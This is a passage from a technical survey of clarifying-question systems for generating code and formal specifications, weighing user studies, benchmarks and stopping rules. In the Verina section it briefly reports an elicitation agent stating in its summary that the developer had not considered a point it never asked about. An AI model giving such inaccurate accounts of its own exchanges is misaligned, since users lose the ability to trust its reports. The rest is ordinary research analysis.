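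The last column reflects both weighting the answers and using more people, an average of 2.5 students per request. Pooling answers works here because the students were all interpreting the same public sentence, but other people can't vote on what one particular user wants. The system can still weight that user's answers and ask about a doubtful point twice, but the study did not measure how much this helps with only one person.

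### How the students compared with experts

The 75% in the last column equals the accuracy of the database experts who originally wrote SQL for these requests. The experts had no candidates from Codex to start from, and they often missed unusual cases. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returned a single name even when two people tied for youngest. A student who sees a small table with two youngest people can notice the problem without knowing any SQL.

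This comparison may favour APEL a little. Two of the researchers used APEL themselves to produce the reference answers, correcting 61 of the 240 expert queries. They kept the expert's version where a request was ambiguous, and an author of the original collection endorsed the corrections. Still, small example databases are good at exposing some kinds of error, and reference answers built from them may still contain others.

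The students made some mistakes because the request had no single right answer. One request was for "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which leaves open whether the room limit applies to houses. Another was for the number of friends Kyle has, but the table listed two students named Kyle. APEL still required a choice, and it didn't use the comments students could add. Some students spent a long time guessing what the writer had meant. In a clarification system, these cases would be among the most useful in the session, because the person has found an ambiguity that the system missed.

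### Specialists who answer for someone else

Fang and colleagues gave each unclear requirement to three of their ten STL specialists, who answered ClarifySTL's questions separately. The researchers compared the resulting formulas in pairs, and on average 87.2% of the pairs matched. If one specialist's formula differs from the other two, two of the three pairs fail to match, and if all three differ, none match. With 12.8% of pairs mismatched, the specialists must have disagreed on about 13% to 19% of the requirements.

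Some of this disagreement may come from the language model that turned the answers into formulas. The quality of the questions matters too. The simple prompting led to more rounds of questions but lowered the score for matching the reference formula from 67.1% to about 62%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the poorer questions led participants to answer inaccurately.

High agreement is a good sign when a sentence is ambiguous and the specialists had to choose between a few readings, but it is harder to interpret when the requirement omits a number. If a requirement says only that "speed is high", three people would rarely pick the same threshold unless they knew the reference formula or shared a convention. The specialists also received written guidelines with examples of the expected responses, and none of them was going to build the system or suffer if the threshold was wrong.

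An engineer who wrote the requirement would know things that these specialists could not, such as the speed at which the brakes overheat. But the engineer might never have settled on a number, and could find the question much harder than a specialist would, since the specialist only has to give a reasonable value. For these engineers, it makes more sense to check whether each person's answers fit what that person decides later than to measure agreement between people, because two engineers with different vehicles should give different answers.

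### People who state their own preferences

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of check with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. One of their three topics was validating email addresses, which is close to a small specification task because people disagree about permitted characters, lengths and domains. Each participant had five minutes. Some wrote a paragraph about which addresses a system should accept. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were sample addresses to accept or reject, yes/no questions about rules, or open-ended questions. Everyone then judged a new set of addresses, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the person had written.

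For email addresses, only the sample addresses significantly improved GPT-4's predictions over those it made with no information about the person. The written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse on average. That difference could be noise, but Li and colleagues also found people whose rules conflicted with their own later judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu". This person had probably not thought of universities. A formalizer that followed the written rule would reject every .edu address. Asking about one such address would have shown that the rule was incomplete.

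This supports asking about cases, as well as Goguen and Linde's earlier point that people often can't describe what they know how to do. But it doesn't prove that the later judgement is correct. A person may accept an odd-looking address in a quick test and still have had a good reason for the stricter rule. Li and colleagues count the judgement as correct by design. A clarification system that has both the rule and the judgement could show the user the conflict and ask which one to keep.

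Yes/no questions predicted people's judgements better than written paragraphs on all three topics, although the groups for moral reasoning were too small to rule out chance. The researchers also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. They found no sign that it had, since people who had answered its questions judged the test items much as people who had only written a paragraph did. However, a comparison of group averages could miss changes that cancel out, and five minutes is a short time to influence anyone.

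### Time, effort and boredom

Li and colleagues write the trade-off between effort and accuracy as a sum to minimize:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

In this formula, s is everything the user has told the system, and C(s) is the time and effort they spent telling it. A measures how far the system's behaviour f̂(s) is from f, the behaviour the user wants, and α and β set the relative importance of C and A. For a dialysis machine, α could be very small, because a wrong limit matters far more than a few more minutes of an engineer's time. For a script that somebody will run once, even one question may be too many. In the experiments, everyone had the same amount of time, so the researchers could compare accuracy without choosing values for α and β.

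People also rated how mentally demanding the task was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answering GPT-4's questions was generally no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and sample cases and yes/no questions tended to be less demanding. This fits the TiCoder study, where people reported less effort with tests than without. Both measures are self-reported and may not reflect how tired people would be after a day of such questions.

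In the longer sessions run by Zhong and colleagues, students took one to two hours to work through 30 requests, not including a 12-minute training video. They answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, so each question took about one to two minutes. Some students found the work boring and said they would not do it again. A few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, because the system measured difficulty only by the number of rows in the database.

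The system also had to avoid inputs that were informative but strange. A randomly generated database might place the United States in Asia, or ask for the maximum of a single number, and this confused people who weren't used to databases. Zhong and colleagues therefore took cell values from real databases where they could and preferred tables of at most 15 rows, although this meant some questions would separate fewer candidates. Some strange inputs remained. In one, sorting people by birthday and by age gave different orders, which can't happen with real people, so there was no sensible way to answer the question even though it separated two queries.

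Fakhoury and colleagues found no significant time overhead from the tests in the TiCoder study, but with about 15 results per assistant, they could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. Time also varied with how people worked. One participant, who stepped through every program mentally and then ran them all, took longer than most and got every task right, but across all participants, time and correctness were uncorrelated (r = 0.016).

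The participants had to find the right program among several, so the tests could save them at least as much time as they took by leaving fewer programs to read. For a user who never looks at the code, every question adds time, and answering helps only if the finished program is closer to what they wanted.

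## How many questions to ask and when to stop

Each question takes the user's time and could get a wrong answer, so a clarification system has to determine when another question is no longer worth asking. The most detailed figures come from simulated users, whose answers take no one's time and are always right.

### TiCoder's benchmark experiment

Alongside their 2024 user study, Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder with seven language models on 427 MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval problems. They deleted the worked examples from the HumanEval descriptions so that the models could not copy tests from them. They counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

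Fakhoury and colleagues used the hidden reference solution to answer questions in the user's place. Its answers were always correct, so they call their results an upper bound on what real users would gain. All seven models are now old, and questions would help less with a newer model that gets more problems right unaided.

GPT-4-32k's pass@1 on MBPP was 67.1% with no questions. When the simulated user judged outputs, it rose to 81.6% after one answer, 82.6% after two and 83.7% after five. The ceiling was 87.4%, the share of problems for which GPT-4-32k wrote at least one correct program.

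Part of the first gain may come from sorting the programs rather than from the user's answer. The 67.1% is the chance that a program picked at random from the model's output is correct. After a question, TiCoder returns the top program from its sorted list, and it could do this sorting without a user. The published results don't show the effect of sorting alone, so we can't tell how much of the 14.4 points came from the answer. The later gains don't have this problem because TiCoder had already sorted the programs.

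Weaker models gained from more questions. CodeGen-6B, a small open model, went from 14.9% on MBPP to 28.6% after one answer, 37.9% after two and 53.7% after five. The second answer added 9.3 points for CodeGen-6B but 1.1 for GPT-4-32k, so the number of questions that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4-32k the benchmark's own tests in the prompt, as a careful user might. On MBPP, pass@1 was 78.3% with one test in the prompt and 80.9% with all of them, compared with 81.6% after one TiCoder question. One well-chosen question may therefore improve accuracy as much as several tests the user has to write. But the comparison favours TiCoder, because it could choose among 100 programs while the prompted model had one attempt.

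A user who also wants to keep tests may have to answer a second question, because TiCoder doesn't return tests the user rejects. In 2022 experiments, Lahiri and colleagues obtained an approved test for 87.1% of MBPP problems after an average of 1.7 questions, and for 95.7% of HumanEval problems after an average of 1.5.

### Three claims that the results do not support

Fakhoury and colleagues state that supplying outputs raised pass@1 by an average of 45.73 points (45.97 in their abstract) within five questions, across all models and both benchmarks. But the 14 gains in their results table average 33.5 points. The stated average may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment, since the abstract mentions four models instead of seven. The four older models in the table average 43.9 points, which is closer, while the three chat models, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4, average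 19.6.

They also state that pass@1 when users judge outputs is always within 9% of pass@1 when users supply them. After five questions, the gap exceeds nine points in five of the 14 cases. For example, CodeGen-6B's pass@1 on HumanEval was 29.6% with judging and 48.1% with supplying. All five cases involve weaker models, which probably propose more wrong outputs for the user to correct. For the three chat models the gap never exceeded 3.1 points, so the claim holds for the models closest to those in use today.

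After one question on MBPP, code-davinci-002 reached 68.4%, below the 69.8% pass@1 that GPT-4-turbo had without any questions. This contradicts the third claim, that code-davinci-002 with one question beat the unaided pass@1 of all three chat models.

### What one more answer is worth

The GPT-4-32k figures give a rough estimate of how much time each answer saves. Suppose, for illustration, that finding and repairing a wrong program takes the user 60 minutes. The first answer raises the chance of a correct program by 14.4 percentage points, which saves 0.144 × 60, or about 8.6 minutes on average. The second raises it by 1.06 points and saves about 38 seconds.

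The last column of the table drops the assumption that the user is always right. It shows the simulated figure multiplied by 0.95ᵏ, the chance that the right program survives k questions if each answer is independently correct 95% of the time.

| Questions | pass@1, every answer right | Repair time saved by the latest answer | pass@1, 95% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% | – | 67.1% |
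| 1 | 81.6% | 8.7 minutes | 77.5% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 38 seconds | 74.6% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 13 seconds | 71.1% |
| 4 | 83.1% | 5 seconds | 67.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 21 seconds | 64.8% |

If answering a question takes a minute, which is at the quick end of the range for Zhong and colleagues' students, the second question is worth asking only when a wrong program would waste more than about 94 minutes. If the answers are slightly unreliable, the second question makes the result worse, and asking five questions is worse than asking none.

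The 95% is a guess. In the TiCoder user study, Fakhoury and colleagues report that the people who judged outputs made no mistakes, but they made only about 26 judgements. With a true error rate of 5%, all 26 would still be correct about one time in four. Better questions would also change the calculation, because a system can usefully ask more questions when the answers are more reliable. *Choose, Don't Label* describes multiple-choice questions about a whole situation, such as what a program should return if a table has several rows for the same user. People answered these 38% more accurately than the questions of earlier methods.

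The table also averages over very different problems. The second answer corrected a net four or five of the 427 problems and made no difference to most of the rest. A system that could detect which problems still had a wrong top-ranked program would question the user only about those, and most stopping rules are meant to do this.

### Fixed budgets and the end of disagreement

TiCoder stops when it reaches a fixed question budget or runs out of tests. (Its loop, as printed in 2022, would allow one question more than the stated maximum.) Researchers have used budgets of three and ten questions for specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. With a fixed budget, users know in advance how much work to expect. The limit applies whether or not their answers are right, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the result and allows as many questions for a clear request as for a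 confusing one.

Another rule is to stop when the remaining candidates no longer disagree. In solver-based synthesis, this guarantees the right program if the user answered every question correctly and the search space contains that program.

Stopping when all the candidates agree is much less reliable when a language model supplies them. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction into STL five times. The translation was wrong 77.8% of the time when the five formulas disagreed, and still wrong 37.5% of the time when they agreed. A system that stopped when all five agreed would have accepted a wrong formula without asking a question for about 27% of all the instructions, which is more than half of the roughly 48% that GPT-5.2 got wrong.

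Some of those errors may not be misreadings. The benchmark compares each formula with a reference and allows only a few standard rewritings, so it could reject an equivalent formula. It also contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so a translator cannot determine from the wording alone which formula is expected.

Disagreement can also continue after the request is clear. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model may give different answers to two rewordings of the same question because it doesn't know the answer. It may also give the same answer to two different questions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, and if the same building is tallest by both measures, comparing answers won't reveal the ambiguity.

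An alternative to comparing answers is to have a model list clarified versions of the request, group those with the same meaning, and measure how spread out the groups are. In tests on questions about text, images and databases, this method scored 63.3 at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones, against 60.9 for comparing answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It takes less computation because the model doesn't generate any answers, but neither method scores high enough to be used alone to decide when to stop asking questions.

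### The expected value of the next answer

Instead of asking whether any doubt remains, a system can estimate whether resolving it is worth the user's time. Let p be the probability that the system's current best candidate is right, and pᵣ the probability that its best candidate will be right after it hears answer r. If a wrong specification costs L and answering costs c, another question is worthwhile when

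L · (Σᵣ P(r) · pᵣ − p) > c.

Suppose that for "remove duplicates", the system gives keep-one a probability of 0.9 and drop-all 0.1, and that a mistake again wastes 60 minutes. An answer from a user who is always right would raise the chance of choosing the correct reading from 0.9 to 1, which saves six minutes on average. A single answer from a user who is right 85% of the time saves nothing, because even if this user chooses drop-all, its probability rises only to 0.39 and keep-one is still more likely. If the system always followed the answer, as TiCoder does, it would be right 85% of the time instead of 90% and lose three minutes on average. With two readings, one answer helps only if the user is more reliable than the system's first guess.

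Looking only one question ahead can also make a system stop too early. If the same user chose drop-all twice, and the two answers were independent, the probability of drop-all would rise to 0.78 and the system should switch to it. Planning to ask twice would save about three minutes, before subtracting the time spent answering, even though the first answer alone would save none. But the answers may not be independent, because a user who misread the first question may well misread the second in the same way.

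Measures from earlier synthesis systems could serve in such a rule, but they leave out the cost of a mistake. Tiwari and colleagues estimate how much information a question would give by sampling programs that fit the answers so far. *Interactive Program Synthesis* includes a score that is high when every possible answer would lead to another highly ranked program, and low when one answer leads only to an implausible program. A system could treat a low score as a reason to stop. Chan and Cotterell's rule of stopping at more than half the probability also leaves out the cost of a mistake, so it might suit a throwaway script but would be too risky for a dialysis machine.

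### Accepting a bounded error to save questions

*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents two algorithms, SampleSy and EpsSy. SampleSy looks for the question whose least helpful answer still rules out the largest share of the remaining programs, weighted by probability. It estimates this from a sample of programs to keep the user's wait short. EpsSy asks fewer questions but has a bounded rate of error.

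For example, take the 1,000 conditions x > 0, x > 1 and so on up to x > 999. If they are equally likely, the best question is about x = 500, which splits them evenly. If x > 0 has a probability of 0.5, it is better to ask about x = 1, which satisfies only x > 0. If x > 0 has a probability of 0.95, a system allowed to be wrong 5% of the time could return it without asking anything.

The bound covers the risk of stopping too early, but not the errors added by wrong answers from the user. It also depends on probabilities that reflect what users want. Ji and colleagues take theirs from a grammar that assigns a probability to each program.

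### Asking only when the model is uncertain

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates robot instructions into LTL one symbol at a time, where a symbol is an operator or a basic fact such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It decides when to ask for help using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's record on past cases to guarantee how often the model will be right on new ones.

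1. At each step, GPT-4o proposes the next symbol ten times. A symbol's confidence is its share of the valid proposals.
2. Before the system goes into use, the researchers run GPT-4o and a second model, DeepSeek v3, on 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, they record the lowest confidence that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step.
3. For a 95% target, they set the threshold so that at least 191 of those 200 values reach it.
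4. On a new instruction, the system lists every symbol whose confidence reaches the threshold. If GPT-4o's list has one symbol, the system uses it. If it has several, DeepSeek v3 makes its own list and the system keeps the symbols on both.
5. If several symbols are still left, the user picks one. If the right symbol isn't there, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

If a new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, its lowest confidence is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The correct symbol is therefore kept at every step with probability at least 191/201, or about 95%.

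Each cell in the table gives the share of correct translations, followed in brackets by the share of instructions for which the user had to answer at least one question.

| Target | Both models | GPT-4o alone | Both models, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% (0%) | 95.3% (30%) | 79.5% (3.5%) |
| 97% | 96.8% (2.5%) | 97.0% (36%) | 80.5% (4%) |
| 99% | 99.2% (4%) | 98.2% (36.5%) | 84.5% (6%) |

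Always using GPT-4o's most frequent symbol, with no help, gave 87.4%. The second model removed most of the questions, and all of them at the 95% target.

The proof assumes what Sundarsingh and colleagues call a "benign user", who picks the correct symbol whenever it is on the list. That is hard for someone who doesn't read LTL. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. The correct formula is F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument). The two formulas first differ after "photo", where the system would have to ask the user whether the next symbol is a closing bracket or ∧.

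User mistakes matter more when the system asks for help more often. With GPT-4o alone and a 99% target, a user who made mistakes on a tenth of the instructions that needed help could lower the success rate by almost four percentage points. With both models, the loss would be at most 0.4 percentage points.

The guarantee also depends on new instructions resembling the calibration set, which covered delivery and transport. The last column shows results for other tasks, such as relaying messages or answering people's questions. At the 99% target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of instructions that prompted a question rose only from 4% to 6%. The correct symbol was often missing from one or both lists, so the system didn't detect that it needed help.

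A more basic limit is that the method can miss ambiguity in an instruction. One calibration instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a package. The delivery could happen at any time, or only once the robot has reached street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and count the second as an error. If both models consistently produce the first reading, the system will never ask a user who meant the second. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when the user reads such sentences differently from whoever prepared the calibration set. A 99% success rate therefore means agreement with that person's reading, which may differ from the user's.

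### Withholding a formula instead of asking

Wang and colleagues' system accepts or withholds each formula without asking the user anything, so it makes no assumptions about the user's answers. It gives each formula a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Half of the score comes from disagreement among the five samples, and the other half comes from translating the formula back into English and having a language model compare the result with the original instruction.

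They then calibrate a cut-off on 600 instructions with known formulas. To keep the risk at 10%, they choose the highest cut-off at which (accepted errors + 1)/601 is no more than 0.10, which allows 59 accepted errors. At that setting, the system accepted only 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL formulas. It accepted 88.9% of the formulas from a model fine-tuned for another logic, but only about 15% of that model's formulas were wrong before filtering.

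The 10% limit applies to the share of all instructions that end with an accepted wrong formula, and withheld formulas count as harmless. When the system accepts formulas for only 34.7% of instructions, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The 29% figure is the one that matters to someone about to run an accepted formula.

Like the guarantee in ConformalNL2LTL, this one depends on new instructions resembling those in the calibration set. Wang and colleagues added a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation. In six tests where the new instructions were simpler or more complex than the calibration instructions, the filter reduced the risk in five and brought it below 10% in four.

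The system could naturally ask the user a question when it withholds a formula. But with GPT-5.2 and STL, it would interrupt the user on about two-thirds of instructions, and the 10% guarantee would not cover the formulas written from the user's answers.

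## Turning the answers into a specification and checking it

The formalizer has to turn the user's few answers into a rule that covers every input. It can get the rule wrong even when the questions were good and the answers correct, so the finished specification needs its own check.

### Questions before formalization on the Verina benchmark

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence on Verina, a benchmark of 189 tasks. Each task provides an English description and a function header, and requires a precondition and a postcondition in Lean. In the baseline, the formalizer wrote the specification from the description and header in one attempt. In the other condition, a second model, the elicitation agent, listed the undecided points, asked up to three or up to ten questions, and wrote a longer English description. The formalizer then translated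 that description in one attempt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, so no person took part. It could see the reference program, the reference conditions and the tests, but had to answer in at most three sentences, without writing Lean or copying the reference conditions word for word. Sonnet 4.6 was also the elicitation agent throughout, while the formalizer varied.

| Formalizer | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Tasks gained / lost (p) | Up to 10 questions | Tasks gained / lost (p) |
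|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 24 / 12 (0.065) | 65.6% | 25 / 13 (0.073) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 17 / 8 (0.108) | 64.6% | 20 / 11 (0.150) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 19 / 18 (1.000) | 60.3% | 24 / 30 (0.497) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 24 / 29 (0.583) | 56.1% | 26 / 34 (0.366) |

None of the eight changes is significant at the 5% level. With GPT-5.6 and three questions, 24 tasks changed for the better and 12 for the worse. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 6.5% of the time, and this is the best of the eight results. When Sonnet 4.6 filled every role, asking questions reduced the number of successful tasks by five at the smaller budget and eight at the larger, which could also be chance.

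The formalizer wrote one specification per task in each condition, and a second run without questions would also have solved a somewhat different set of tasks from the first. Allaham and colleagues did not repeat this baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 24 gains and 12 losses would have appeared without questions. The baseline also lacked the longer English description, which might help or hurt by itself. Because the agent held a new conversation for each formalizer, we can't use the table to rank the formalizers.

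In the best case, the agent asked an average of 2.61 questions per task at the smaller budget, or about 490 in total, for a net gain of 12 tasks. At the larger budget it asked 6.93 per task, or about 1,310 in total, and the net gain was again 12. That is about 41 questions per additional correct specification at the smaller budget and 109 at the larger one. If each answer takes a minute, the user would spend about 41 minutes or nearly two hours on each additional specification. With the larger budget, four more advanced tasks and four fewer basic ones succeeded, but differences that small may be due to chance.

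### Success on all tasks and success among specifications that compile

A specification with a syntax or type error does not compile in Lean. The percentages in the table are shares of all 189 tasks, with such specifications counted as failures. Allaham and colleagues also report the share of correct specifications among those that compile, and this share can rise while the share of all tasks falls, or the reverse.

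With Sonnet 4.6 as formalizer and three questions, the number of correct specifications fell from 114 to 109, and the number that compiled fell from 162 to 147. The share of compiling specifications that were correct therefore rose from 70.4% to 74.1%. This need not mean that any specification improved, because the result would be the same if five correct and ten wrong specifications had stopped compiling.

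With GPT-5.6, six more specifications compiled, and the share of compiled specifications that were correct rose from 67.9% to 72.5%. At the old rate, the six extra specifications would have added about four correct ones. The other eight gains came from the higher rate.

For someone who needs a specification, success on all tasks is the relevant measure. But compile errors are less serious than a specification that compiles but has the wrong meaning, which nothing reports. Lean reports compile errors immediately, and a system could have the formalizer try again without involving the user.

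### Why postconditions account for the largest losses

A precondition is often short. In two of the study's three detailed examples it is just `True`, which allows any input. The postcondition has to relate every possible result to its input. The answers tend to make it longer, and one faulty clause is enough to fail the task.

Verina tests four properties separately. For postconditions, it uses "soundness" to mean rejecting wrong results, the reverse of the usage in earlier sections, so the table describes the properties instead of naming them. The table shows the change in the number of tasks that passed each check.

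| Formalizer and budget | Precondition accepts valid inputs | Precondition rejects invalid inputs | Postcondition accepts right results | Postcondition rejects wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 questions | −3 | +3 | −7 | −13 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 10 questions | −6 | +6 | −15 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 10 questions | −1 | +5 | −11 | −6 |
| GPT-5.6, 3 questions | +4 | +3 | +6 | +9 |

A postcondition that doesn't compile fails both of its checks. With Sonnet 4.6, 15 fewer specifications compiled at the smaller budget and 17 fewer at the larger, so Lean errors alone could explain most of its losses. With Claude Sonnet 5, only three fewer specifications compiled at the larger budget, so most of its losses probably came from the content of the postconditions or from checks that Verina could not settle.

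The appendix describes three tasks that GPT-5.6 solved without questions but failed after them. In one, the new specification relied on helper functions and didn't compile. In another, Verina couldn't confirm that a longer postcondition about the ends and the middle of an array accepted the right results. In the third, clauses about membership and order replaced an exact filter and accepted wrong results. Suppose, for example, that a function should keep the even numbers in [2,2,3]. A rule that the result must contain every even number in the list and nothing else, in the original order, accepts [2] as well as the correct [2,2], because it doesn't count copies.

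### What the questions repaired

One of GPT-5.6's gains corrected a real error. The task was to average two integers, a and b, and the original postcondition was

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 · result ≤ a + b + 1.

For a = 1 and b = 0, the inequality postcondition accepts both 0 and 1. The agent asked whether to keep an inequality or use exact division. The simulated user chose exact integer division, so the postcondition became result = (a + b)/2. A person would have found it easier to say whether the average of 1 and 0 should be 0 or 1. If negative numbers are allowed, there is also a choice of how to round, since (−1 + 0)/2 is −1 in Lean but 0 in C.

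Two other gains did not correct any known error. In one case, the task was to find the longest common prefix of two lists of characters. The original postcondition required the result to be a prefix of both lists and at least as long as every other common prefix, which matches the description. But "every other common prefix" ranges over infinitely many lists, and Verina could not settle six of its 16 checks on the postcondition. After three questions, the formalizer wrote an equivalent version that compares only particular lengths and characters, and that version passed every check.

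In one of those three questions, the agent asked how many clauses the postcondition should have and what each one was. The simulated user listed five clauses in English, presumably from the reference it could see. A person who just wants the longest common prefix could not have given that answer. The agent also wrote in its summary that the developer hadn't considered whether to state uniqueness separately, although it had never asked about that.

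The other such gain was on run-length encoding, which turns "aaabbc" into the pairs (a,3), (b,2), (c,1). The description lists three properties of a correct encoding, and the original postcondition included all three. The questions were about how to express them in Lean.

Allaham and colleagues do not say how many of the 24 gains were corrections and how many were rewordings that Verina could confirm. A rewording has some value, because a specification is more useful when a machine can check it, but it does not bring the specification closer to what the user meant.

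### How accurate ClarifySTL's formulas are

The evidence for ClarifySTL comes from real people, ten specialists who answered its questions themselves. Fang and colleagues report 67.1% formula accuracy on DeepSTL, one of their two test collections, compared with 52.8% for KGST, the best earlier system, which asks no questions.

Formula accuracy is the share of symbols in the reference formula that the generated formula has in the same position, not the share of formulas that are correct. Suppose the reference is G[0,30](x2 < 0.5) and the system writes F[0,30](x2 < 0.5). If each number, name and sign counts as one symbol, ten of the 11 match, for a score of 91%. But the reference requires x2 to be below 0.5 for the whole 30 seconds, while the generated formula requires it for at least one moment. b ∧ a scores only 33% against a ∧ b, although they mean the same thing.

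Fang and colleagues also generated sample signals and counted how often each formula's result matched the reference's. For DeepSTL, ClarifySTL's results matched on 82.7% of the signals, compared with 70.3% for KGST. This is better evidence of fidelity and shows a similar improvement.

On the unclear requirements alone, people judged 91.5% to 98.4% of ClarifySTL's final formulas correct, depending on the type of defect and the collection. These scores may be so much higher because people accept equivalent formulas that the symbol count penalizes. The judges may also have missed some mistakes, as Fang and colleagues did in their own worked example.

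### Asking with a generic prompt

Fang and colleagues also used a single prompt with a few examples to have five general models do the whole task, including detecting problems and writing the questions. The table gives formula accuracy with and without questions.

| Model | DeepSTL, no questions | DeepSTL, with questions | STL-DivEn, no questions | STL-DivEn, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
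| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 38.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| KGST | 52.8% | – | 57.2% | – |
| ClarifySTL | – | 67.1% | – | 70.7% |

Asking clarifying questions helped all five general models on DeepSTL and hurt all five on STL-DivEn. The comparison on sample signals shows the same pattern. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive methods perform better than direct translation, and do not mention the losses on STL-DivEn.

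STL-DivEn seems to have at least as many problems to ask about as DeepSTL, since the researchers counted 449 defects in its test requirements and 429 in DeepSTL's. More of STL-DivEn's defects were ambiguities of meaning, such as when a time window starts (212, compared with 117 in DeepSTL). The general models handled this type worst, with about 60% of their formulas on STL-DivEn judged correct. A poor question about a time window may have led to an answer that made the formula worse.

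### Separating the questions from the formalizer

Unlike the general models, ClarifySTL has trained detectors and specialized question-writing, and its formalizer is a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on thousands of requirements from the same collections. Without fine-tuning, the same Llama model scored 30.2% on DeepSTL. KGST, which also fine-tunes that model and then has GPT-4o revise the formula using retrieved examples, reached 52.8%. Training and revision together therefore added about 23 points without any questions, compared with four to six points from generic questions.

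Fang and colleagues do not report how ClarifySTL's formalizer performs without clarification, which would be the most informative comparison. If KGST is a fair substitute for that baseline, clarification added 14.3 points.

The researchers removed one clarification stage at a time. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points without the ambiguity stage and by 13.4 points without the vagueness stage. If these effects simply add up, the formalizer alone would score about 41%, and clarification would be worth about 26 points. That contribution could be larger or smaller if the stages affect each other. In any case, ClarifySTL's 21-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet with generic questions can't all be due to better questions.

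### Correcting the formula for the 30 seconds

In ClarifySTL's worked example, the user asked for the 30-second period to start when x1 first exceeds 0.2, but the printed formula, F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5), starts it at second 0.

The simplest repair puts the second time window inside the first:

G[10,150](x1 > 0.2 → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5))

Now the 30 seconds start when x1 exceeds 0.2, but they start again at every later moment when x1 is still above 0.2, which is stricter than what the user said. The formula needs the operator U, "until", to refer to the first moment only. A U[0,140] B means that B is true at some moment in the next 140 seconds and A is true at every moment up to then. In Fang and colleagues' definition, A must also be true at the moment when B is, so a formula saying that x1 stays at or below 0.2 until it exceeds 0.2 can never be true.

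The following formula avoids this problem. A machine evaluates it from second 10, so that seconds 10 to 150 become [0,140]:

F[0,140](x1 > 0.2) → ((x1 > 0.2 → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)) U[0,140] (x1 > 0.2))

If x1 never exceeds 0.2 in the window, the formula requires nothing. If it does, the part before U has to hold up to some moment when x1 is above 0.2. It holds automatically while x1 is at or below 0.2, so it first matters when x1 first exceeds 0.2, and from that moment x2 must stay below 0.5 for 30 seconds. The formula can stop there, so later moments impose nothing further. (This assumes that the signal is recorded at separate moments, so that there is a first one above 0.2.)

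The table shows three signals in which x1 is above 0.2 only from second 100 to second 105.

| x2 is below 0.5 only during | Printed formula | Every moment above 0.2 | First moment above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds 0 to 30 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Seconds 100 to 130 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Seconds 100 to 135 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

The corrected formula still contains a choice that nobody asked the user about. If x1 is already above 0.2 at second 10, the 30 seconds start then, even though x1 may have crossed the threshold earlier.

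In a sample of 50 ambiguous requirements, two annotators judged that GPT-4o's rewritten English matched the user's answer about 99% of the time. The mistake in the worked example comes later, in the step from English to formula. The user could catch it by judging a concrete signal, such as the one in the first row.

### Checking a specification against approved and altered outputs

A system can check the finished specification against tests the user has approved, even before there is a program. Lahiri describes checking soundness by confirming that the specification accepts each test's approved output, and completeness by altering that output and confirming that the specification rejects the altered version.

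Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the common elements of two arrays. It has two conditions:

- if x is in the result, x is in both arrays
- no element appears twice in the result

Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies both of its conditions. The correction replaces "if" with "exactly if", so that every common element must also be in the result. For example, if the user has approved [2,3] as the output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the corrected specification rejects an empty result for those inputs.

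| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], approved | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3,2] | Accepts | Accepts |

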